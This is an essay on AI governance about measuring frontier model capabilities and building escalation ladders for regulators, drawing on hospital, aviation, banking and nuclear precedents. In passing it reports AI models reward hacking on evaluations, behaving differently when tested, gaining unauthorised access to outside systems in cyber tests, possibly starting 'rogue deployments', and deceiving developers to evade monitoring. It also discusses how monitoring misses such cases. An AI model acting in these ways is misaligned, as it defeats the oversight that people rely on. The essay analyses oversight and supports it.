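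Most such mistakes make a model look less capable than it is. The main exception is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get credit for work it has not done. METR has human reviewers check suspicious runs for this. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks per model, and METR does not have the staff to test every release. When METR last updated its public list in May, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

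Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

Evaluators with small budgets can also underestimate a model, because they measure only what it does with little computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies can give their own models far more computing power than outsiders can. Regulators should ask for scores at several levels of spending. A score that was still rising when the money ran out is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

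### Models and evidence that outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside a company can test a model that the company keeps to itself. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and the most capable was an unreleased system it called Model 2, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. Leaving out such models can hide a trend as well as a single danger. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone were consistent with Mythos being a one-off jump and progress otherwise being no faster than before, but that this explanation no longer fit once the internal models were included.

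Outside reviewers with access to a company's internal data cannot always publish what they find. Anthropic gave METR a wide range of internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions. But readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which outsiders would have struggled to work out on their own.

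Missing evidence can also be mistaken for reassuring evidence. METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey about how far the company's models could automate research. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of other evidence, but found that the report did not adequately establish this.

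METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* shows the same split between conclusion and evidence. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

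This review was fairly light. It drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reasoning is more worrying than the verdict, because reassurance that depends on limited capabilities stops holding as models improve, and METR says it is finding capabilities harder to measure.

### What 300 clean trials prove

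Suppose evaluators run 300 trials and the model never fails, where a failure might mean giving dangerous help. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

A model that fails once in 100 uses has about a 4.9% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. After 300 clean trials, evaluators can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean trials at about $3/n$. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, evaluators would need about 30,000 clean trials.

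At a 1% failure rate, a model with a million relevant uses a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Similarly, a model that never succeeds at a dangerous task in a limited number of trials could still have a 1% chance of success per attempt. An attacker with that chance who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated runs of the same task provide less evidence than runs of different tasks. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If repeats nearly always give the same result, then 300 runs on 50 tasks are closer to 50 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 6%. METR (2026) estimated that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. Almost none of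 those tasks could be faulty, because a model cannot score 99% if 2% of the tasks are broken.

The formula also assumes that the evaluators notice every failure. If they notice only a share $s$ of them, the limit becomes

$$p \le \frac{3}{ns}$$

With $s = 0.5$, 300 clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of 2%. When Volkswagen's cars were tested on rollers, $s$ was close to zero, so no number of passes could have shown what the cars emitted on the road.

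### Checking the test itself

A regulator can estimate $s$ by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airport security services do this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. For AI, a developer could train a harmless but unusual skill into a copy of a model and test whether evaluators who know nothing about it find it. A regulator could also insert invented incidents into the logs that a company's monitoring system checks. If the evaluators find 40 of 50 planted cases, $s$ is about 80% and the limit after 300 clean trials rises to 1.25%. Because fifty cases is a small sample, the true $s$ could be as low as about 66%, which would raise the limit to 1.5%. The planted cases also have to resemble the real danger, or evaluators who find them may still miss it.

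Anthropic ran something like this check by accident. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone had misconfigured the tests, giving the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR.

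Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a scan that misses half of all incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. Staff also knew about these four incidents when they designed the scan. Several hundred planted cases would have been a much better test.

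The fourth incident also supports independent access, because the company found it while preparing to show its records to someone else. Outsiders can learn even more by testing unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise in which METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw private information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" running without human knowledge. Nobody could have reached that conclusion from public models alone. All four companies had agreed to take part, but a regulator also needs access to companies that would refuse.

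Several unrelated measures are most useful when their results disagree, as those of the road and roller tests did. A regulator could compare benchmark scores with the share of real research tasks that models complete inside the company, and with incidents in actual use. It should decide beforehand how large a gap needs an explanation, because otherwise people will tend to believe whichever number suits them.

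### Treating lost measurement as a trigger

Sometimes none of these remedies will restore a usable measurement in time. The regime can then treat the loss itself as a trigger, as Anthropic in effect did with its ASL-3 safeguards. But Anthropic decided for itself when its evidence had become too weak. A regulator would need conditions that somebody else can check, such as these:

| Loss of measurement | Sign that it has happened | First response |
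|---|---|---|
| The test is too easy | The margin of error extends past the threshold | Extra safeguards, and a deadline for a harder test |
| The test misses too much | Evaluators find fewer than 80% of planted cases | A repeat with a better set-up before anyone relies on the result |
| Nobody independent can look | The developer refuses access or withholds evidence from the regulator | No release of a more capable model until it cooperates |
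| Measures disagree | The gap is larger than the agreed limit | No release of a more capable model until the developer explains the gap |

An obvious objection is that such a trigger would fire constantly. If a regulator had tied one to METR's 16-hour limit, it would have fired by May 2026 and stayed on at least until METR published its longer tasks in November, covering every model at or above the level of Mythos Preview. Officials may stop responding to a trigger that stays on for six months, and developers could fairly complain that the regulator was punishing them for the evaluators' slow work.

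The alarm would have been accurate, though. The top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview was more than six times the bottom, so outsiders did not know how capable it was at long tasks. A better test would also switch the alarm off, which gives developers a reason to pay for one before the old test runs out of hard tasks. The regulator can also narrow the rule so that it does not fire if a separate measure still rules out the danger in question. For example, a shortage of hard software tasks is no reason to restrict a model over biological weapons if laboratory trials clearly show that it gives little help with them.

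When a test has simply become too easy, the response should be extra security and closer monitoring, which are tolerable even if they stay in place most of the time. A halt until the evidence became clear might never end.

A developer that causes the loss by refusing access or withholding evidence has less reason to complain about a restriction, because it can end the restriction by providing them. Regulators withheld approval for Volkswagen's new diesels while drivers kept using the old ones. An AI regulator could likewise leave a company's existing models on sale and block only the next one.

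## Making a crossed threshold lead to action

An accurate measurement prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Hospitals provide good evidence of how often people fail to act, because staff record warning signs and researchers can later check whether anyone called for help.

### Hospital emergency teams

Patients on ordinary wards often have abnormal breathing, pulse or blood pressure for some time before a cardiac arrest. Many hospitals therefore have a medical emergency team with intensive care skills, which comes when a patient meets written calling criteria. In the Australian MERIT trial, the criteria included a pulse below 40 or above 140 beats a minute and a systolic blood pressure below 90. Staff could also call the team if they were seriously worried about a patient whose readings were normal.

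MERIT randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce such a team and 11 to continue as before. The 12 hospitals trained their staff for four months and attached the criteria to every identity badge. For the next six months, the investigators counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Hospitals with teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*). But the rates of serious events were similar, at 5.31 per 1,000 with teams and 5.86 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

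One likely reason is that staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The criteria also missed more than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care, according to *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial. If both figures are right, staff responded to a warning sign by calling the team in fewer than 15% of these admissions.

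The MERIT trial was probably too small to show whether emergency teams work, according to Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams proves more difficult than anticipated*. Serious events were rarer, and varied more between hospitals, than the investigators had expected, so detecting a 30% reduction would have required more than 100 hospitals. Later pooled studies suggest that the teams reduce deaths and cardiac arrests.

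Other studies found the same reluctance to call. *Documenting Rapid Response System afferent limb failure and associated patient outcomes* (Trinkle and Flabouris, 2011) examined 575 emergencies over six months. In 22.8% of them, staff had recorded a reading that met the criteria in the previous 24 hours but had not called. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed nine studies in which calls were late or missing for 21.4% to 57% of patients who met the criteria. In the study with the highest figure, 15% of the patients with delayed calls died in hospital, compared with 8% of the others. The delay may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups could have differed in other ways.

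In *Responding to medical emergencies*, Bucknall, Jones and colleagues (2013) took one set of readings from each of 1,688 patients in ten hospitals with emergency teams. They told the ward manager whenever a patient met the hospital's criteria for calling the team. This happened 55 times, and the team never reviewed the patient within 30 minutes. Some of these patients may already have been under treatment, but they all met criteria that their own hospital had chosen.

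### Why staff did not call

In one study that Difonzo describes, 51.8% of failures to call the team happened because bedside staff believed the problem was under control. Hierarchy also matters. In a survey of Canadian nurses, 75.9% said they would alert the responsible doctor before calling the team, and 15.4% feared criticism.

Interviews show a similar pattern. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies with 599 participants and found that unclear accountability, fear, hierarchy and overconfidence all discouraged staff from calling for help. Staff called more readily when they felt they had a "license to escalate". A junior evaluator at an AI regulator could face similar pressures when a product launch is at stake and the director would rather wait for another test.

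Better monitoring does not ensure that staff act when a threshold is crossed. In one study in Difonzo's review, wards with automatic monitors recorded patients' vital signs more completely than ordinary wards (96% against 74%), but their staff failed to call for help for 81% of the patients who needed it, against 53% on the ordinary wards. The gap may reflect fuller records exposing failures that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but staff on the monitored wards still did not call for most of the patients who needed help.

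*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* points out that these failures all arise from relying on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. It proposes notifying senior staff elsewhere automatically, so that one person's hesitation cannot stop the message. Practice may also help. At one hospital, 22% of calls were delayed five years after the system began, down from 40.3% in an earlier group of patients.

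### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

In November the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling such a failure. In December its own risk analysis projected further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. The FAA still let the aircraft fly, reasoning that pilots who knew the procedure could manage until Boeing had a fix ready. A forecast spread over decades can make the risk in the next few months look small, but this one also gave the FAA a reason to keep checking whether pilots could do what the plan required.

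Boeing's own tests suggested that some pilots could not handle this failure. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that a Boeing test pilot had struggled with it in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Yet on 14 February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety described the Lion Air crash to lawmakers as a "one off" and attributed it to poor piloting.

FAA engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. They concluded in a report that Boeing's original safety documents were too unclear for an independent reviewer to understand the system. Managers were still reviewing that report when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The House committee later wrote that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety"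 after the first crash, Good Morning America reported.

Some FAA engineers recommended grounding the 737 Max because the two crashes looked alike, but senior officials decided against it, Shepardson reported for Reuters. One engineer estimated that the risk was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allowed, with a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to the NZ Herald. The FAA wanted more detailed flight data first, as AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* explains. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after every other country had done so, according to KTVZ.

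The harm came from the delay during the 132 days between the crashes, though those last three days attracted much of the criticism. If the engineer's estimate was right and the risk was constant, waiting three days carried about a 1.4% chance of another crash. That is a large risk to take for slightly better data, when a grounding can be reversed. The longer delay is more instructive. The FAA had a forecast of fatal crashes and a plan that depended on an untested assumption about pilots, but it had no date for grounding the aircraft if the fix was late.

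The engineer's estimate after the second crash had a similar weakness. It was far above a written guideline, but exceeding the guideline did not automatically ground the planes. An official still had to decide whether to ground them, and could wait for more data without breaking a rule.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors had a similar problem with Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies. It grew rapidly during the pandemic and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss. Customers rushed to withdraw their money the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10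 March.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. It found that supervisors had recorded weaknesses in how the bank managed its cash and its exposure to interest rates. As the bank grew, they were slow to see how serious these weaknesses were, and once they did, they failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough. Staff told the reviewers they felt they needed more evidence than before to justify acting. Supervisors were still preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, when the bank failed.

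Later audits by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, also found that supervisors had spotted problems but escalated too slowly. The GAO criticised the Federal Reserve's procedures for lacking clear criteria on when to move from a warning to a stronger measure. Without such criteria, a supervisor can keep sending warning letters that look like action instead of escalating.

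This case was harder than it looks in hindsight. Supervisors criticise many banks that never fail, and forcing a bank to sell bonds at a loss might have started the panic they wanted to prevent. That risk is a reason to act earlier, while the bank is still growing and nobody is frightened.

### Prompt corrective action

American law already has a remedy for slow escalation. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses far larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a system that takes some decisions away from supervisors.

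The law uses capital as its signal. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors suffer. The law sorts banks into categories by their ratio of capital to assets. A bank that falls below the adequate level must submit a plan to rebuild its capital and accept limits on growth, which tighten as the ratio drops. For a bank in the lowest category, the regulator must take control within a fixed period or record why another course would be better.

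The GAO evaluated the system in 2011, after the financial crisis. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through the process. The main fault was the system's reliance on reported capital, which falls only after a bank admits that loans have gone bad. That can be long after it made them. Other measures, such as poor earnings, shortages of cash and heavy lending to one sector, gave earlier warning.

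The mandatory steps may still have been useful, despite the evaluation's findings. Some banks probably raised money to avoid crossing a threshold, and they would not appear among the failures. Regulators also told the GAO that the system helped them close banks in an orderly way. But requiring action when a threshold is crossed cannot make up for a signal that arrives late.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows the gap this left. The bank's official capital ratios stayed healthy until shortly before it failed, because accounting rules let it leave out much of the fall in the value of its bonds. The automatic rule depended on those ratios, so it was not triggered in time, and the supervisors who had seen the real weaknesses were not required to act quickly. The GAO has since asked Congress to consider mandatory triggers based on measures other than capital.

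### The nuclear action matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a broader set of signals. It grades inspection findings and performance measures at each nuclear plant by colour, from green for little safety significance through white and yellow to red. A table called the action matrix sets the response to each combination of colours. A plant with only green results gets the normal programme of inspections. One white finding leads to an extra inspection, while several white findings or a yellow one lead to a deeper investigation. At the most severe level of the table, the NRC can order a plant to stay shut.

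The matrix also sets how senior the NRC official dealing with the company must be at each level, so a worsening record automatically goes to someone with more authority. A similar rule might have helped the FAA engineers whose report was waiting for managers. Staff can depart from the matrix only with a written explanation and approval from the top of the agency.

The colours still depend on people finding the problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, although the plant's ratings had been good. Companies can also dispute whether a finding is green or white, which can delay the extra inspection. An AI regulator could avoid that delay by applying the stricter grade until the dispute is over.

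### Automatic rules and discretion

An automatic rule is fast and leaves little room for lobbying. It changes companies' behaviour before anyone crosses the threshold, because they have a reason to prepare for a response they know is certain. It also spares officials the personal risk of raising the alarm. But discretion lets officials take account of a faulty test or a danger missing from the list.

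A regulator can get much of the benefit of both by making the response automatic and letting officials cancel it. The earlier example of a test that is right 90% of the time produced 140 alarms, of which 45 were correct. Suppose officials manage to decide only half of these cases before a deadline, and get 90% of those decisions right. The outcome then depends heavily on what happens to the cases they never reach:

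| If officials have not decided by the deadline | Dangerous models restricted (out of 45) | Safe models restricted (out of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 20 | 5 |
| The restriction takes effect | 43 | 52 |

Making the restriction the default more than doubles the number of dangerous models that officials catch, but adds about 47 needless restrictions. This is worthwhile if restricting a dangerous model prevents more than about three times the loss that a restriction causes. Extra security easily meets that condition, but a long halt may not. The needless restrictions also give the regulator and the developer a reason to resolve the remaining cases quickly.

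Gaming a threshold is harder to prevent. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that banks chose favourable assumptions when they calculated how risky their assets were. International regulators responded by requiring a bank's figure to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. A developer that runs its own evaluations has similar freedom, and if the threshold is fixed, it also knows exactly how low a score it needs.

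Keeping the threshold secret would reduce this temptation, but it would also stop developers from preparing and make it harder for outsiders to see whether the regulator had ignored a crossed threshold. It is better to publish the threshold and vary the test questions.

### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta proposes a system for AI that adjusts requirements continuously and adds hard triggers for sudden changes. The proposal covers models that companies use internally. It borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. The equivalent for AI is a "buffer" of extra testing, audits and restrictions.

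Three measures set the size of the buffer. One estimates how much damage a misbehaving model $m$ could do:

$$\text{ECAR}(m) = C(m) \cdot A(m) \cdot R(m)$$

Here $C$ is effective training compute, $A$ is the model's autonomy and $R$ is its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. Both $A$ and $R$ run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Another measure adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model:

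$$\text{CRTH}(m) = \sum_i h_i \cdot \iota_i \cdot \alpha_i$$

Each evaluator's hours $h_i$ count for less if the evaluator is not independent ($\iota_i$) or has limited access to the model ($\alpha_i$). The remaining measure is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta works through an invented model with a training compute of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. All the thresholds are illustrative.

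| Measure | Model's result | Requirement or boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Potential damage, best estimate | $3.15 \times 10^{25}$ | Top tier starts at $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Potential damage, cautious estimate | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ | Top tier starts at $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Weighted testing hours | 588, from 1,680 actual hours | At least 1,000 |
| Consistency of safe behaviour | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

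The regulator uses the cautious estimate, which puts the model in the top tier because its developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do. The developer must then disconnect the model from its software production system until an independent audit, and may not give it more users or tools. This is one of the best ideas in the proposal, since a company that withholds information faces a stricter rule instead of gaining a delay. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, FAA engineers were kept busy with Boeing's unclear documents while the aircraft flew.

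The hard triggers address the fault the GAO found in prompt corrective action. Because averages over recent months will lag behind a sudden jump, a dangerous result on a capability evaluation can tighten the controls at once. Mehta would also measure the averages over weeks or a few quarters, because AI changes much faster than bank lending.

Regulators would repeat the banking mistake, however, if they took $C$, the measure of potential damage, from raw training compute. Even with the highest possible autonomy, a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would score only $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ at the example's cautious reach of 0.25, too low for Mehta's top tier. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Mehta's term "effective" compute could account for better algorithms, but the example uses the figure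 the developer disclosed.

Scoring autonomy relative to the rest of the industry also misses increases that all companies share. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, each would keep the same value of $A$ and the buffers would not grow. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage and proposes a separate index of how fast the whole industry is advancing, but that index is based partly on the same scores. A fixed scale would be safer, even if regulators had to extend it as models improved.

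A developer could easily meet the testing requirement without involving any outsiders. The model in the invented example is 412 weighted hours short, and about 1,370 more hours from the developer's own staff would close the gap. The requirement should therefore include a minimum number of independent hours. It would also need a rule on access, because the developer can reduce how much independent hours count by limiting testers' access. In the example, 80 hours from a government institute count as only 32 for this reason.

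Mehta would relax the buffers when progress slows, partly because rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. Relaxing them suits banking better than AI, because a slowdown gives regulators more time but doesn't make a model that can help someone build a weapon any less dangerous.

The proposal is less complete on who must act. It assigns reports to specialist working groups in advance and gives them prepared plans, which is clearly better than deciding in a crisis. But a central coordinator would keep final discretion over the size of the buffers, though it would have to explain its decisions publicly. The worked example ends with a list of restrictions, without a named official or deadline. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had discretion and good information, and they still acted too slowly. Mehta acknowledges that the scheme would start as a voluntary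 pilot, and that its ratios and tiers could give false assurance if the underlying measurements are poor.

### A template ladder

The ladder below fills those gaps. It uses biological weapons and loss of control as examples, and the numbers are starting points for a regulator to adjust.

| Signal | Threshold | Action | Responsible person | Deadline | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | More than $10^{25}$ operations, or an expected score above the warning level | Full evaluation, and preparation of stronger safeguards | Developer's head of safety | Before staff use the model for anything except testing | Nobody may use the model |
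| Capability evaluation | The result cannot rule out serious help with a biological weapon | Stronger safeguards and tighter protection of the weights | Regulator's head of evaluation | 14 days | The safeguards become compulsory on day 15 |
| Developer's test and an independent laboratory trial | Both show serious help | No release, or withdrawal of the dangerous abilities from a released model | Regulator's director | 7 days | The restriction starts on day 8 and lapses after six months unless a review confirms it |
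| Security or control incident | Credible evidence of stolen weights or a model acting outside its developer's control | Suspension of the affected systems and an alert to security agencies | Regulator's duty officer | 24 hours | The developer must suspend the systems itself |

The deadlines shorten as the danger becomes more immediate. If a dangerous capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days, and a well-placed trigger can allow for that growth. A thief can copy weights in much less time, so the duty officer needs the power to act without first reaching the director. Each responsible person also needs a named deputy who takes over automatically, since an alarm can come during a holiday.

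Officials may cancel or weaken a response before the deadline, but only in writing, with reasons that the regulator later publishes. Asking for more data should not extend the deadline. Under this rule, the FAA could have waited for flight data in March 2019, but the aircraft would have been grounded in the meantime.

Evaluators should be able to start the process without their manager's permission, just as nurses in MERIT could call the team when they were worried. An estimate above the threshold should go immediately to the responsible person and to somebody outside the evaluator's chain of command. To keep out minor complaints, the regulator can limit this channel to the risks on the ladder and begin with a quick second look.

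Developers need a reason to do their part when a threshold is crossed. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. A company could post a bond that it would lose if its trigger was met and it did nothing. A company that writes its own trigger has a motive to set it too high, so the bond would work better if a regulator set the threshold. Filing plans in advance would also reveal conflicts, such as two companies relying on the same small group of outside experts in an emergency.

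Most of the defaults in the table would need legal force, and the AI bills now before the US Congress differ in which of these powers they would grant.

A regulator should also measure whether people respond, as Bucknall and colleagues did in hospitals. It can run unannounced drills, feeding in a realistic alarm and recording how long the right safeguard takes to start working. If a test detects 90% of real dangers and officials respond in time to 60% of alarms, they will act in time on 54% of the dangers. A perfect test would raise that to only 60%, while responding to 90% of alarms would raise it to 81%.

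## What current AI laws and proposals would trigger

No government has a complete ladder of this kind in force. Most existing AI laws require companies to report problems, and the powers to stop a model are either very general or still in draft. Six questions help to compare these laws and proposals: which signal starts the process, what threshold it must reach, who decides, how strong the evidence must be, how fast the response comes, and what happens if nobody decides.

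### State laws that require reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the usual deadline at 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

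Several kinds of incident count only after someone has been harmed, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. One useful exception is that if a model tricks its developer to get around monitoring, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody was hurt.

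Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires the state to restrict a model in response to a report, however alarming, or gives it the power to do so. If officials do nothing, the model stays in use. Either state can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks the rules, but SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a leading model. SB 53 also leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 models because they fall below its threshold of 10^26 training operations.

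### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, and it gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission can evaluate the model and require safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Article 93 also lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and can use them before anyone has been hurt.

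The Act's code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, adds deadlines for incident reports. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines do not apply to the Commission, which may act on a report. If it does not, the model stays on the market. The FAA also had no deadline to act between the two 737 MAX crashes.

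### The withdrawal of June 2026

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Participation was voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are rules about what technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

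The department acted three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, so the American government can move fast. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials had taken AI's security risks more seriously since April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. But no AI law specified which capabilities would lead the department to pull a model, or what Anthropic had to change to get it back. Without a stated threshold, other developers could learn little about how to avoid the same treatment. Outsiders also have no agreed standard for judging whether the alarm was false or whether the 19 days made anyone safer.

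OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in October the legal publication Lawfare called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. A licensing system without published criteria can stop a model quickly, but developers can't tell exactly what to prepare for.

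### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this improvisation with a written procedure. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing a 269-page discussion draft. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Bullock thought the discussion draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but called it harmful on balance because it would have overridden those laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

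The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains how the July version would work. The largest developers would each hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. If the evaluator decided a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could lead to a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

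Much of this is well designed. An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, would normally cover modified versions of the same model, and would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The July bill also counts the theft of model weights as an incident, even if no one has yet used them to do harm.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves unclear how close harm must be for a risk to count as imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would have to show that the risk exists now, but not that the deaths are close. A judge might instead give "imminent" its ordinary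 meaning and require that the harm itself be close. A model that gives serious help with biological weapons, when nobody knows of a planned attack, would meet the first test but not the second. Congress could settle the question by stating that a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards is enough.

The evaluator's ordinary standard, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is also loose. The bill gives no common unit for comparing the two, and a model that promised great medical advances could pass while carrying a risk few people would accept.

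The evaluator must act quickly, but the Secretary has no deadline after a referral. The Secretary only has to consider an order, and the model stays in use in the meantime. Congress would receive every order issued, but this requirement would not cover a decision to do nothing. A simple fix would be for a provisional restriction to take effect automatically a few days after a referral unless the Secretary rejected it in writing.

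Expiry dates protect companies from forgotten or vindictive orders, but they also mean that a restriction ends unless the government renews it. Keeping a model restricted for 20 months, the time Anthropic took to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, would require a provisional order, a final order and about six renewals, each with a new finding.

The July bill uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations, so its emergency orders would also exclude models below that level. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, although it should be lowered as algorithms improve.

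Safety groups want binding safety standards as well as emergency powers. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders to have the government set these standards instead of leaving them to companies. The revised FRONTIER Act still does not include them, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft

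The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials do nothing, the model stays off the market, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it stays in use. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

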